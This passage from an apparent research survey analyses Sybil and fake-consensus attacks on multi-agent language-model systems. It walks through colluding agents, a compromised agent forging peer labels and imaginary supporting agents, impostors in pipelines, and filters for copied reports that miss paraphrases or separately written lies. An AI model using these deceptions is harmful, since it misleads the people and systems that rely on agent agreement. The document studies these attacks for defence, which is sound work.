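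An attacker who adds identities to a group increases both their number and their share of the membership, and these can have different effects. *How does adversarial influence scale in multi-agent systems?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) relates the damage to both, according to Huang and colleagues. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often as the number of malicious agents increased in a group of fixed size. When the malicious share stayed at 20 percent and the group grew from 5 to 20 agents, attacks succeeded slightly less often, even though the number of malicious agents rose from one to four. This is reassuring for a company that controls its membership and can keep the malicious share low, but on an open network an attacker can raise that share by registering identities faster than honest parties join.

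Adding honest members doesn't always dilute an attacker's influence. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), one covert attacker joined a team that discussed programming problems. As the team grew from three to six agents, accuracy fell from 56 to 31 percent, though larger teams may also have had more trouble coordinating for reasons unrelated to the attacker. In *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026), one compromised agent increased harmful outputs by 14 to 32 percentage points in systems of two to eight agents, with no clear trend by size. The compromised agent always had an important role, such as combining the others' work, and that role may have mattered more than the proportion of agents compromised. Flint et al. (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size can change collective behaviour in nonlinear ways even without an attacker.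 Results from ten agents may therefore not hold for a network of a thousand.

### Colluding assistants and a verifier

A study set in healthcare also reports that more attackers did more harm, but its design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025), a language model acted as a doctor while its assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment. A small trial on single questions used two, four or six colluding assistants. A doctor told to respect majority opinion prescribed correctly with two and wrongly with four or six. A doctor with a fixed rule to accept any recommendation from more than three assistants did the same, but in that case the researchers had set the threshold themselves.

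A larger trial used 50 clinical questions and four assistants. The attack succeeded every time against the doctor with the fixed rule, and 98 percent of the time against both the doctor that respected the majority and a third doctor, which had no instruction to follow anyone. In the small trial, the third doctor had failed with only two assistants, while the doctor that respected the majority had not. It would be strange if the lack of an instruction to follow the others made a doctor easier to sway.

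The scoring is a better explanation. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference prescription, including a different dose or frequency, as a successful attack, and the third doctor often named the right drug but the wrong dose. They reported no results for doctors without colluding assistants, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused. The clearest finding is therefore only that an agent instructed to follow the majority will follow a false majority.

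Bashir and colleagues also added a verifier, a separate agent that checked the doctor's prescription against medical guidelines and could overrule it. Attack success fell to zero and accuracy rose to 100 percent. But the verifier had access to the reference answers used for scoring, so it could hardly fail. The result shows how much an independent and correct source can help when a system has one. A hospital may have reliable guidelines for common drugs, but a purchasing agent has no similar reference to check whether an unknown supplier will deliver on time.

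### Attackers who coordinate

A single controller can coordinate its identities more easily than separate attackers can coordinate with each other. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coordination might add to an attack. It placed two attackers among five agents, who worked for up to three rounds on each question about general knowledge, mathematics or programming. In the independent attacks, both attackers tried to mislead the group without a joint plan. In the coordinated attacks, they used one of three strategies: endorsing each other and challenging anyone who disagreed, concentrating their criticism on one honest member, or rejecting everything that outsiders said. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the group chose a wrong answer, averaged over five sets of questions.

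| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: confident false facts | 31.6 | 32.4 | 47.4 |
| Independent: disruptive personality | 28.0 | 32.8 | 26.8 |
| Coordinated: endorse each other | 46.4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| Coordinated: discredit one member | 42.8 | 50.6 | 47.8 |
| Coordinated: reject all outsiders | 43.8 | 43.8 | 54.4 |

Coordination seems to help attackers, but how much depends on the model and the task. Mutual endorsement beat the stronger of the two independent attacks by about 15 points on DeepSeek-V3.1 and 19 points on Qwen3-32B, but by only 6 points on Qwen3-235B. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-235B was more vulnerable to independent attackers who stated false facts confidently (53 percent) than to mutual endorsement (46 percent).

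The comparison also varies more than coordination. The coordinated attackers used different arguments and put more pressure on honest agents who disagreed, and a lone attacker could have used some of these tactics. A cleaner test would keep the messages similar and vary only whether the attackers supported the same false answer. Bashir and colleagues write that isolated wrong suggestions rarely misled their doctor, but their tables don't include a condition with isolated suggestions.

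Even with these limits, the results give defenders a reason to look for coordination as well as limit registrations. Two identities that praise each other leave a visible pattern that a monitor could try to detect, while a single persuasive attacker does not.

### Why the results differ

Length of exposure explains some of the gap between the 13 percent that Soffer and colleagues reported and the 45 percent that Huang and colleagues reported. In the group chats, attackers could repeat their claim for 16 rounds, answer objections and benefit from each agent they converted. In *Who's the Mole?*, accuracy also fell as the discussion grew from one round to four. But repetition can't explain the whole gap, because most models in the group chats had reached half of their final level after a single round.

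The experiments also used different kinds of questions. A model can check its peers' answer to a logic puzzle by solving the puzzle again, but for a painter's birthplace it has to choose between its own memory and what others tell it. Whether a supplier delivers on time is more like the birthplace question, but harder, because the purchasing agent has no memory of the supplier. Experiments in which agents already knew the answer can't show how much false peers influence an agent that starts with no opinion. The effect could well be larger. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of five agents came closer to that position, because each agent started with only part of the evidence. One deceptive agent drew members towards a false answer and made the group less certain.

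The agents also had different instructions. Huang and colleagues didn't warn their agents about attackers or assign any of them to check facts. One of the doctors in the healthcare study was told to respect the majority. Warning agents that some of their peers may be false might make them resist false agreement more strongly, but it might also make them reject true reports. These experiments didn't measure that trade-off.

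Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. When Soffer and colleagues asked their models to reason before answering, conformity to seven wrong peers with no group label fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and most effects of the group labels disappeared. Ko and colleagues, however, found that a model trained to reason was about as susceptible to wrong peers as the other models. Soffer and colleagues also cite research in which reasoning made models less likely to accept a correct consensus, so reasoning that protects an agent from fake consensus may also reduce what it gains from consulting its peers.

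These studies provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Soffer and colleagues and Tao and colleagues used only open models, and Huang and colleagues used a mixture of open models and small or fast commercial ones. Ko and colleagues used older systems such as GPT-4o.

Better models may resist false peers more often, but attackers can use better models too. Ko and colleagues found that more capable attackers were generally more persuasive, and that longer arguments for the wrong answer also reduced accuracy. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, a deceptive agent running on a 405-billion-parameter model reduced the system's win rate by 12 points, about twice the reduction caused by an agent running on an 8-billion-parameter model. With the larger deceptive agent included, the system performed worse than its aggregator would have alone.

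## Can copied reports be told from independent ones by their content?

An agent that reads six favourable answers about a supplier sees only the text, not who wrote each answer or what each writer had looked at. It could try to work this out from the text, for example by treating answers with similar wording as copies and counting them once. Bara proves that no method of this kind can be right in every case, because copied and independent reports can be identical word for word. Comparing texts can still catch a lot of copying, but it can't catch liars who write their stories separately.

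### When a report adds nothing

Bara makes the idea of an "epistemic Sybil" exact with a quantity from information theory. Let Θ be the true state of affairs (here, whether the supplier delivers on time), *R* the reports an agent already holds, and *Z* a new report. *Z* is an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much *Z* would reduce uncertainty about Θ, on average, for an ideal reasoner who already had *R* and knew how all the reports came about. If it is zero, learning *Z* doesn't change that reasoner's belief about Θ.

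Counting controllers can overstate the evidence, as when agents from separate companies repeat the same article, but it can also understate the evidence. If one company's agent sends one report based on port records and another based on interviews with customers, the second report adds information even though the controller is the same. Whether a report adds anything also depends on what the receiving agent already has, since the first copy to arrive is informative and later copies aren't. The same account may therefore be useful to one agent and redundant to another, so no one could keep a blacklist of epistemic Sybils.

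In a more extreme case, a supplier is equally likely to praise itself whether or not it delivers on time, so even the first of its six answers carries no information about its punctuality.

If several reports come only from one document, together they can't contain more information about the supplier than the document does, however many agents rewrite it. Bara calls this "no-minting", and it follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. The result assumes that the agents add nothing of their own. But a language model that paraphrases a report may also correct it using something it learned in training, and that correction can be new evidence.

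### Two reports that match

Two reports are enough to show the impossibility result. Suppose the supplier is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and two peers say it is reliable. The agent knows that each peer is right 70 percent of the time.

If the second peer copied the first, its answer adds no information, and the agent should put the probability that the supplier is reliable at 0.70. If the peers checked separately, the chance that both say yes is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when the supplier is reliable and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it isn't. The agent should then put the probability that the supplier is reliable at 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

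The agent receives the same two messages in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both, even though the correct answers are 0.70 and 0.845. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in each case. Choosing an answer at random can't bring the expected error below that in both cases. The argument resembles the one about three generals, in which a lieutenant receives the same messages in two situations that require different actions.

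The error from mistaking copied reports for independent ones grows with the number of reports. Five matching reports from independent peers justify a belief of 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 0.986. If four of the reports are copies of the fifth, the justified belief is still 0.70. An agent that treats the copies as independent calculates odds of about 69 to 1 instead of 7 to 3.

The agent could instead estimate how often its peers copy. If it thinks half of all pairs are copies, its belief after two matching answers should be about 0.75. This is sensible on average if the estimate is right, but an attacker can copy more often than the agent expects.

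Real reports contain more than a yes or a no, and Bara doesn't argue that their wording is useless. For example, two reports that share an odd phrase probably have a common origin. The theorem rules out a content test that is always right, but it doesn't establish how accurate a test could be on the reports that agents actually receive.

### Several readings of one source

It would also be a mistake to count every group of reports with a common source as one report. Suppose several agents estimate the supplier's average delivery time from the same shipping log. If the log leaves out some late orders, the omission affects every estimate. The agents may also misread the log, but if they do so independently, averaging their estimates partly cancels those errors.

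Bara models this with two equations:

E = Θ + ε

Rᵢ = E + ηᵢ

Here Θ is the true value, *E* is the figure in the source and *Rᵢ* is agent *i*'s report. The source's error ε has variance σ², and the reading error ηᵢ has variance ν². The average of *m* reports has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*m*. Extra reports shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged.

The correlation between two agents' errors is *r* = σ² / (σ² + ν²). It determines the effective number of reports, which is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand:

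m / (1 + r(m − 1))

If *r* is 0, all *m* reports count in full, and if *r* is 1, together they count as one. With *r* = 0.33, two reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, eight are worth 2.4, and 32 are worth about 2.85. However many reports there are, their worth can't exceed 1/*r*, which is about three in this case.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households. It is exact in Bara's model, where errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports has the same correlation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones when the correlation is 0.3, and 1.27 when it is 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are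 slightly too high.

Agents that run on the same model may also misread a source in the same way. If γ is the correlation between their reading errors, the overall correlation rises to

r = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

and the ceiling falls. Averaging removes only the part of the reading error that differs between agents. A mistake that the model makes every time survives however many copies of the model read the log.

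### One memo and 32 reports

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies, which it couldn't have learned in training. Each memo stated the revenue of one division, gave a second division's revenue as a percentage of the first, and gave a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to calculate the total. The total in each memo differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so even a correct calculation would have been somewhat off.

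A statistical formula then combined the reports as if they were independent, producing a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The range contained the true revenue for 94.0 percent of 300 companies when each had one report, but for only 26.3 percent when each had 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports made the combined estimates only slightly more accurate, but the formula narrowed the range as if they came from 32 separate investigations.

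Large numbers of reports did no harm when their evidence was independent. Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo, the range contained the true revenue 40.0 percent of the time. When each came from its own memo, with its own random error, the figure was 92.7 percent. A formula that accounted for which reports shared a memo raised the first figure to 86.0 percent and left the second unchanged.

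Even when the formula accounted for which reports shared a memo, its coverage fell as the number of reports on one memo grew. At 32 reports, the range contained the true revenue only 85.0 percent of the time. The formula assumed that the model's reading errors were independent, but the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.719. With this correlation in the formula, coverage was between 94.0 and 95.3 percent. Bara decided to run this check only after the simpler formula had failed, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests, although the estimate came from separate data.

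The repeated mistakes raise the overall correlation from 0.33 to about 0.81, so 32 reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones instead of 2.85. A stronger model would presumably make fewer arithmetic errors, but that would leave even less for extra readings to correct, since a perfect reader gets everything from the memo the first time.

### Comparing the text

Bara also tested a filter that estimates the number of sources from the text. It converts each report's written explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups reports whose lists are close together, and counts each group once. Every test used four reports, drawn from either one memo or four. Bara replaced the explanations with stock text in either similar or different wording and left the revenue estimates unchanged.

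Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.425, while changing the true number of memos from one to four shifted it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting the filter's threshold couldn't solve the problem, because at every threshold the filter either merged at least 84.6 percent of the pairs with different memos but similar wording, or separated at least 84.6 percent of the pairs with the same memo but different wording.

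This test was deliberately harsh. The stock text described the general task and contained nothing from the particular memo, so the filter could not identify the memo from it. The result shows how such a filter fails when an attacker completely controls the wording, but it is weak evidence about ordinary reports, which often retain traces of their sources.

News articles provide a more realistic test, because outlets often legitimately reprint one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a filter that looks for shared runs of five words on a sample of 200,000 English articles, and it linked 18.9 percent to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled, 123 involved real copying,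 mostly because the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or licensed the same piece. The other pairs shared only standard text, such as a login page.

The filter recognised 92 percent of lightly edited reprints. But when three language models each paraphrased 200 articles, it recognised none of the 600 paraphrases.

Another filter did much better by ignoring the wording and comparing details such as names, dates and figures. A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or another number, while a rewriter keeps the original's details. The filter labels a later article a copy if fewer than 40 percent of its details are new. It caught between 81 and 91 percent of the machine rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles about the same event. When Metales and colleagues told a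 model to add a few invented details to its rewrites, the filter still caught 74 percent of them.

It flagged only 11 of 63 pairs of articles in which journalists had rewritten the same source, such as an agency story or a press release. Journalists who rework a press release usually add names and figures of their own. Some of these additions may be real evidence, so the article is partly a copy and partly independent, which a filter that must choose one label can't represent.

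Attackers can also gain by making many copies. If a filter catches 92 percent of copies and its misses are independent, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of ten copies will get through and look like a second source. In practice, the misses may cluster, which helps the defender. Metales and colleagues made 20 sets of ten machine rewrites, and at least one rewrite got past the detail-based filter in 15 percent of the sets, compared with the 46 percent expected if misses were independent.

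Neither filter can detect parties that agree on a false claim and then write their reports separately, because no report is a copy of another. The supplier could easily do this with its six accounts by having a language model write a different delivery history for each, with its own dates, ports and order numbers. A filter that looks for new details would then find many in every report.

### Honest agents make the same mistakes

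Agents can also agree for a bad reason when there is no attacker, copying or shared document. Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, and they tend to get the same questions wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it "confabulation consensus" when several agents settle on the same mistaken reasoning.

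*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this effect in language models that judge which of two answers is better. The main group had ten judges: five open models, each with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the formula above the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one set of comparisons. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, because errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was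 only 0.07.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even greater overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right in almost every such case. Kohli found that only a small part of the shortfall was due to some questions being harder than others, which would produce shared errors even among independent judges.

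The same problem appears on factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts at a mathematics problem are worth 2.6 independent votes if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and reports that giving each attempt a different strategy did not fix this.

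These shared errors make content even less reliable for judging who controls an identity. Ten honest agents that run on one model may give the same wrong answer for the same reasons and so appear to share a controller, while one attacker's six accounts on six different models may look more diverse than those ten agents.

The effective number of reports also doesn't measure accuracy. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones, and their majority decision was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed group of eleven frontier and open models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority decision was right only 91.5 percent of the time because its weaker members made more mistakes.

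An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues showed this by reversing the correct answers on some comparisons where judges with a common bias had strongly supported the worse answer. The votes stayed the same and more majority decisions were now wrong, yet the calculated effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An agent relying on this number alone would have become more confident in a less reliable group.

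### Recording where reports come from

Since the text can't settle how many sources there are, an agent needs other information, such as provenance, a record of the sources and earlier messages behind each report. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends such records after an experiment in which agents read one shared feed. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50 percent both when the agents took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. A record of which fragments supported each conclusion, and which connections an agent had added, could help later agents see that the conclusions rested on the same material.

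Many models make little use of citation links that show whether reports share an origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on sets of web pages that made the same claim about an invented subject. Each set came in two versions that differed only in two citation links. In one version, all the pages relied on a single origin, and in the other they relied on two independent origins. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as established for 4 of 100 sets with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 also responded strongly to the links. The other nine models responded weakly or not at all, including GPT-4o, which presented the claim as established every time.

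Telling a model what type of source lay behind a claim helped more than showing it the citations. When Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a full map of the citations, it still presented 22 of 30 poorly supported claims as established. When they told it the source type, it presented none of them as established. But models also followed this information when it was wrong. In a related experiment, models that received an incorrect verdict from another model presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. A record of sources therefore protects an agent only if whoever writes it is honest and competent.

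The strongest recent models can weight correlated reports correctly if they know the correlation. Shao and colleagues told models how accurate each report was and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports almost exactly the correct weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three reports that always agreed as 2.9 independent ones, when it should have counted them as one. For the strongest models, the main obstacle is that the accuracy and correlation figures aren't provided in a real network.

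An attacker also has reason to falsify the record, because a Sybil identity gains influence by looking independent. It can hide the source it shares with the others or invent separate ones. Models may give weight to these claims about sources without checking them, as they did with peers' group labels and credentials. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that cues about where a proposed answer came from changed how far models moved towards it.

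False information about where reports came from can also discredit honest ones. Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro three differently worded reports of each of 80 invented claims, and it accepted every claim. When a note described the reports as rewrites of one story, it accepted only 36 percent of the claims, though it had no way to check the note. With three identical reports and a note that they came from one source, it rejected true and false claims alike. An attacker who could attach such notes to the four honest answers in the supplier example might not need many false identities. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, largely ignored the notes, so an accurate warning wouldn't have protected them.

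Even an honest record includes only the connections that someone knew about. Two agents might cite separate surveys that questioned the same customers. Two models might share a false belief from their training data, which no list of consulted documents would reveal. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a proposal for tracking the evidence behind agents' reusable skills, therefore warns that a lack of recorded links between two sources doesn't prove they are independent. Links are also often missing from the record. Jiao and colleagues suggest inferring them from quotations, publication dates and similar text, but this brings back the uncertainty of comparing texts.

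Even a complete record wouldn't be enough for an agent to decide how much weight to give each report. It could show that three reports share a source, but not whether their errors have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9. Counting each source once is a common shortcut, but it can discard real evidence. In one condition, Shao and colleagues labelled three reports as coming from the same source although their errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed these reports correctly on their own, but gave worse answers when instructed to count each source once. Any rule for combining reports therefore needs an estimate of the correlation between their errors as well as a list of sources.

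Some honest parties also have reasons to keep their sources private. A journalist may want to show that two reports came from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic methods might let someone prove that two reports share no recorded source without revealing the sources, but leaves the design of such a system open.

Finally, an attacker can create several sources. The supplier could set up six customer companies, have each publish its own delivery records, and let six agents cite one company each. Every citation would be accurate, and the record would show six separate evidence roots. To prevent this, a network would have to control who can create a source that counts as separate, for example by checking identities or making new identities expensive.

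## Does making identities costly or verified stop the attack?

Charging for identities or checking who owns them can limit an attacker only if the receiver can verify which identity sent each message. In many agent systems the receiver can't, so an attacker can fake messages from additional agents no matter how much registration costs.

### Several voices in one message

Cui and Du tested such an attack on debates among four agents, one of which they had compromised with planted instructions. The debate software gave each agent its peers' answers as text, with a short label before each one to mark it as another agent's. The compromised agent wrote the same wrong solution three times in one message and copied the label before the second and third versions. It also claimed that 100 widely recognised and powerful agents had reached the same answer with complete confidence. Each honest agent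 therefore read three copies of the wrong solution and one solution from each of the other two honest agents.

The group's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 26.67 percent on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 86.67 percent to 46.67 percent on questions about logical fallacies. The attack was about as damaging when Cui and Du enlarged the group to six agents and still compromised only one.

These figures are rough. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests small sets of questions. The false message also left out the steps where a reader might have spotted the error, and it claimed 50 rounds of checking. Cui and Du didn't test the same wrong solution written only once, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the imaginary agents and how much from the persuasive text.

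An attacker can also take another agent's place. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied systems in which agents pass work along a fixed sequence, for example from a planner to researchers to a reviewer. The software typically recognises an agent by its position, so it treats whatever program responds at the researcher's turn as the researcher. If a request fails and the software repeats it, a different program could answer the second time. In 45 of 147 logs from ordinary benchmark runs, agents repeated failed requests without checking that they had reached the same program. The logs contained no attackers, so they show an opportunity for the attack but not how often anyone uses it.

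Bappy and colleagues then replaced up to two of three parallel agents in a test system with impostors. Later agents accepted and passed on the impostors' false material in 76 to 78 percent of runs, depending on which of three language models the system used. Reviewing agents filtered out some of it, so the final answers suffered less than under the other attacks in the study. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the design of the system matters much more than the choice of model. This is unsurprising for impostors, because a model can't check credentials that the software doesn't give it.

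### What a signature proves

Both attacks have a fairly ordinary remedy. Each agent signs its messages with a private key, and the receiving software checks the signature against a list of registered keys before the language model reads the message. The software then places each message in a separate field, adds the sender's name itself, and removes any text that imitates its own labels. A message with three solutions counts as one answer from one identity. In the pipeline, a program that answers a repeated request has to sign with the researcher's key. The signature should also cover the question and the time, or an attacker could reuse an old answer as a reply to a new question.

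Checking signatures protects a vote count better than it protects a language model's judgment. The sentence about 100 powerful agents is still in the message after the check. Software that counts signed answers will ignore that sentence, but a model that reads the message may be influenced by it. Soffer and colleagues found that models give weight to descriptions of their peers that they cannot check.

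A signature also doesn't show how many other keys the sender has. Douceur suggested a public key's fingerprint as a natural form of identity because nobody can forge it and it lasts from one conversation to the next. But any computer can create new keys in a fraction of a second. He observed that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with permanence and forgery, and little with whether two identities belong to different parties.

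### Douceur's resource tests

Douceur described three tests of whether strangers are separate parties, each based on a different resource. A machine can ask the strangers to reply within a short time, which tests their network connections. It can send each one a large amount of random data to store and later ask for excerpts, which tests their storage. Or it can give each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but almost none to check.

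In the puzzle, the tester picks a random number *y*, and the stranger has to find numbers *x* and *z* such that applying a standard scrambling function to *x*, *y* and *z* together gives a binary number ending in *n* zeros. The only known method is to try one candidate after another. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the tester can still check a solution in one step.

These tests can't require more resources than the weakest honest participant has, so an attacker with *r* times those resources can pass as about *r* participants. If the network admits agents that run on ordinary laptops, someone who rents computing power equal to 1,000 laptops can pass as about 1,000 agents.

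Even this limit holds only if the network tests everyone at the same moment. If the puzzle takes a laptop ten minutes, an attacker with one laptop can solve it for one identity after another and have 144 identities after a day and more than 4,000 after a month. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts, so an attacker must keep storing the data for every identity. But a serious storage test fills most of an honest participant's disk for as long as it lasts.

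The members of the network also have to coordinate when they test newcomers. Suppose 100 honest members test at different times, and each member accepts anyone whom five others have already tested. An attacker with the resources of one laptop can show a different identity to each group of five and end up with 20 identities that everyone accepts. Such coordination seems especially unrealistic for agents that join and leave at any hour. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an older review of 90 papers, nevertheless found that researchers proposed resource tests more often than any other solution.

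A test that newcomers take whenever they arrive requires computation for each identity, but it can't cap the number of identities.

### What each barrier makes scarce

Every barrier to new identities relies on something that an attacker can't produce freely.

| Barrier | What is scarce | Who can get a lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Computing power and electricity | Anyone who can rent a data centre |
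| Proof of stake | Money locked up in the system | Anyone with capital |
| Refundable deposit | Money for a limited time | Anyone who can borrow |
| Fee | Money | Anyone who expects to gain more than the fee |
| Certification | An authority's approval | Anyone who can set up companies or obtain false papers |
| Proof of personhood | Human beings | Anyone who can persuade or pay people to lend their credentials |

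Cryptocurrencies use proof of work and proof of stake to weight participants by their resources instead of counting identities. In Bitcoin, a participant's chance of adding the next batch of transactions to the shared record is proportional to its computing power. Splitting that power among 100 identities leaves the total chance unchanged. Proof of stake works the same way, but with money that participants lock up instead of computing power. These rules are sybilproof, meaning no one gains by adding identities.

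This works for a payment record because the participants mainly need to agree on one order of valid transactions, and many different orders would be acceptable. A purchasing agent, however, needs to know whether a supplier delivers on time. If the agent weighted its peers' answers by computing power or wealth, the supplier would no longer gain by splitting into six accounts, but a supplier with enough of either could outweigh four honest peers with a single account.

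A deposit can do more if the network keeps it when an answer turns out to be false. This puts a price on lying as well as on joining. But someone has to decide which answers were false, and that decision becomes a target for the same attack. Honest agents would also lose deposits when they make mistakes. In the supplier example, peers are right 80 percent of the time, so an honest peer that stakes $100 on each answer would lose $20 per answer on average.

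Certification relies on the authority to stop one party from obtaining many identities. If a network accepts company registrations, for example, the supplier could register six companies. Reid and colleagues also note that checks based on state documents, phone numbers or payment cards are hard to extend to very large numbers of users.

Proof of personhood tries to give each human exactly one credential. One method, the pseudonym party, asks people to gather at the same time in many places and gives each attendee one token. Nobody can collect a second token because that would require attending two gatherings at once. The Idena network instead asks people worldwide to solve picture puzzles in the same two-minute window. Both methods meet Douceur's conditions unusually well. Unlike tests of computing power, they test everyone simultaneously and rely on a resource that people have in roughly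 equal amounts, their presence or attention.

Idena's puzzles work only while they are hard for machines, since one person could otherwise have a model solve hundreds at once. World ID needs no simultaneous test because it scans each person's iris with a special device and compares the resulting code with those of everyone already registered. But people need access to the device. Biometric systems that compare faces also make more false matches as the register grows, so they turn away more people who have never registered.

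### When an attack is worth the price

An attacker that needs *k* identities, each of which costs *c*, makes a profit if

G > kc − R

where *G* is the gain from the attack and *R* is whatever the attacker gets back through refunds or by using the identities again.

Suppose the supplier would make $5,000 in profit from the order. A registration fee of $850 would make six accounts cost $5,100, slightly more than the attack brings in. If the fee were a deposit that the network returned after a month, the supplier could borrow the $5,100 at 6 percent annual interest and pay only about $26.

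Reusing accounts has a similar effect. The supplier can show the same six accounts to the next buyer, so after two orders it has gained $10,000 for $5,100. To make the attack unprofitable against ten buyers, the network would have to charge more than $8,333 per account. Removing accounts after their first false answer would prevent reuse, but only if someone notices that the answer was false and knows which other accounts to remove.

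Honest participants pay the same fee and usually have less to gain. A large firm that runs twenty agents, each under its own name, would pay $17,000 at the lower price, more than three times what the supplier pays for its attack. A small business might decide that answering strangers' questions isn't worth $850. If it leaves, the supplier needs fewer accounts to win a majority, so a fee that is too high can make the attack cheaper.

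Charging a small fee for the first identity and more for each further one would be fairer to small participants. But the honest firm with twenty agents would pay the most, and the scheme only works if the network can tell which identities have the same owner. If it can't, the supplier can register each of its six accounts as a first identity and pay the small fee each time. A network could instead make newcomers wait before they gain any influence, but an attacker can let many accounts wait at once.

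### Free identities on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are supposed only to watch, shows what can happen when identities are free. It opened in late January 2026 and did not limit how many agents one person could register. Wiz, a cloud security company whose researchers found the site's database open to anyone, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents per owner. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that Gal Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, could have registered a million agents in minutes.

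The average doesn't mean that a typical owner ran 88 agents. Linking an agent to a human was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected data from the site until 9 March and found about 121,000 agents that had posted, and 106,916 accounts on the social network X that Moltbook listed as owners of agents. Only eight of those accounts had more than one agent. These counts would fit with Wiz's if most of the 1.5 million registered agents had no owner on record and never posted.

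The data from Zerhoudi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that Moltbook had no bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts. The median owner account had no followers, 98.8 percent used the default picture, and 71.1 percent had neither a picture nor a description. Some of these accounts may belong to people who joined X just to register one agent, but the data don't distinguish them from accounts that one person opened in bulk.

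The agents' behaviour suggests at least some shared control. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs such as identical posts under different names, numbered variants of one name, and closely matched activity. It found at least one sign for 3,734 of 27,270 agents, or 13.7 percent. One command for creating cryptocurrency tokens appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The 13.7 percent is not a count of Sybil identities, since the signs also included agents replying to their own posts, which takes only one identity. Despite the evidence of shared control, almost no agents on the site would have broken a rule of one agent per X account.

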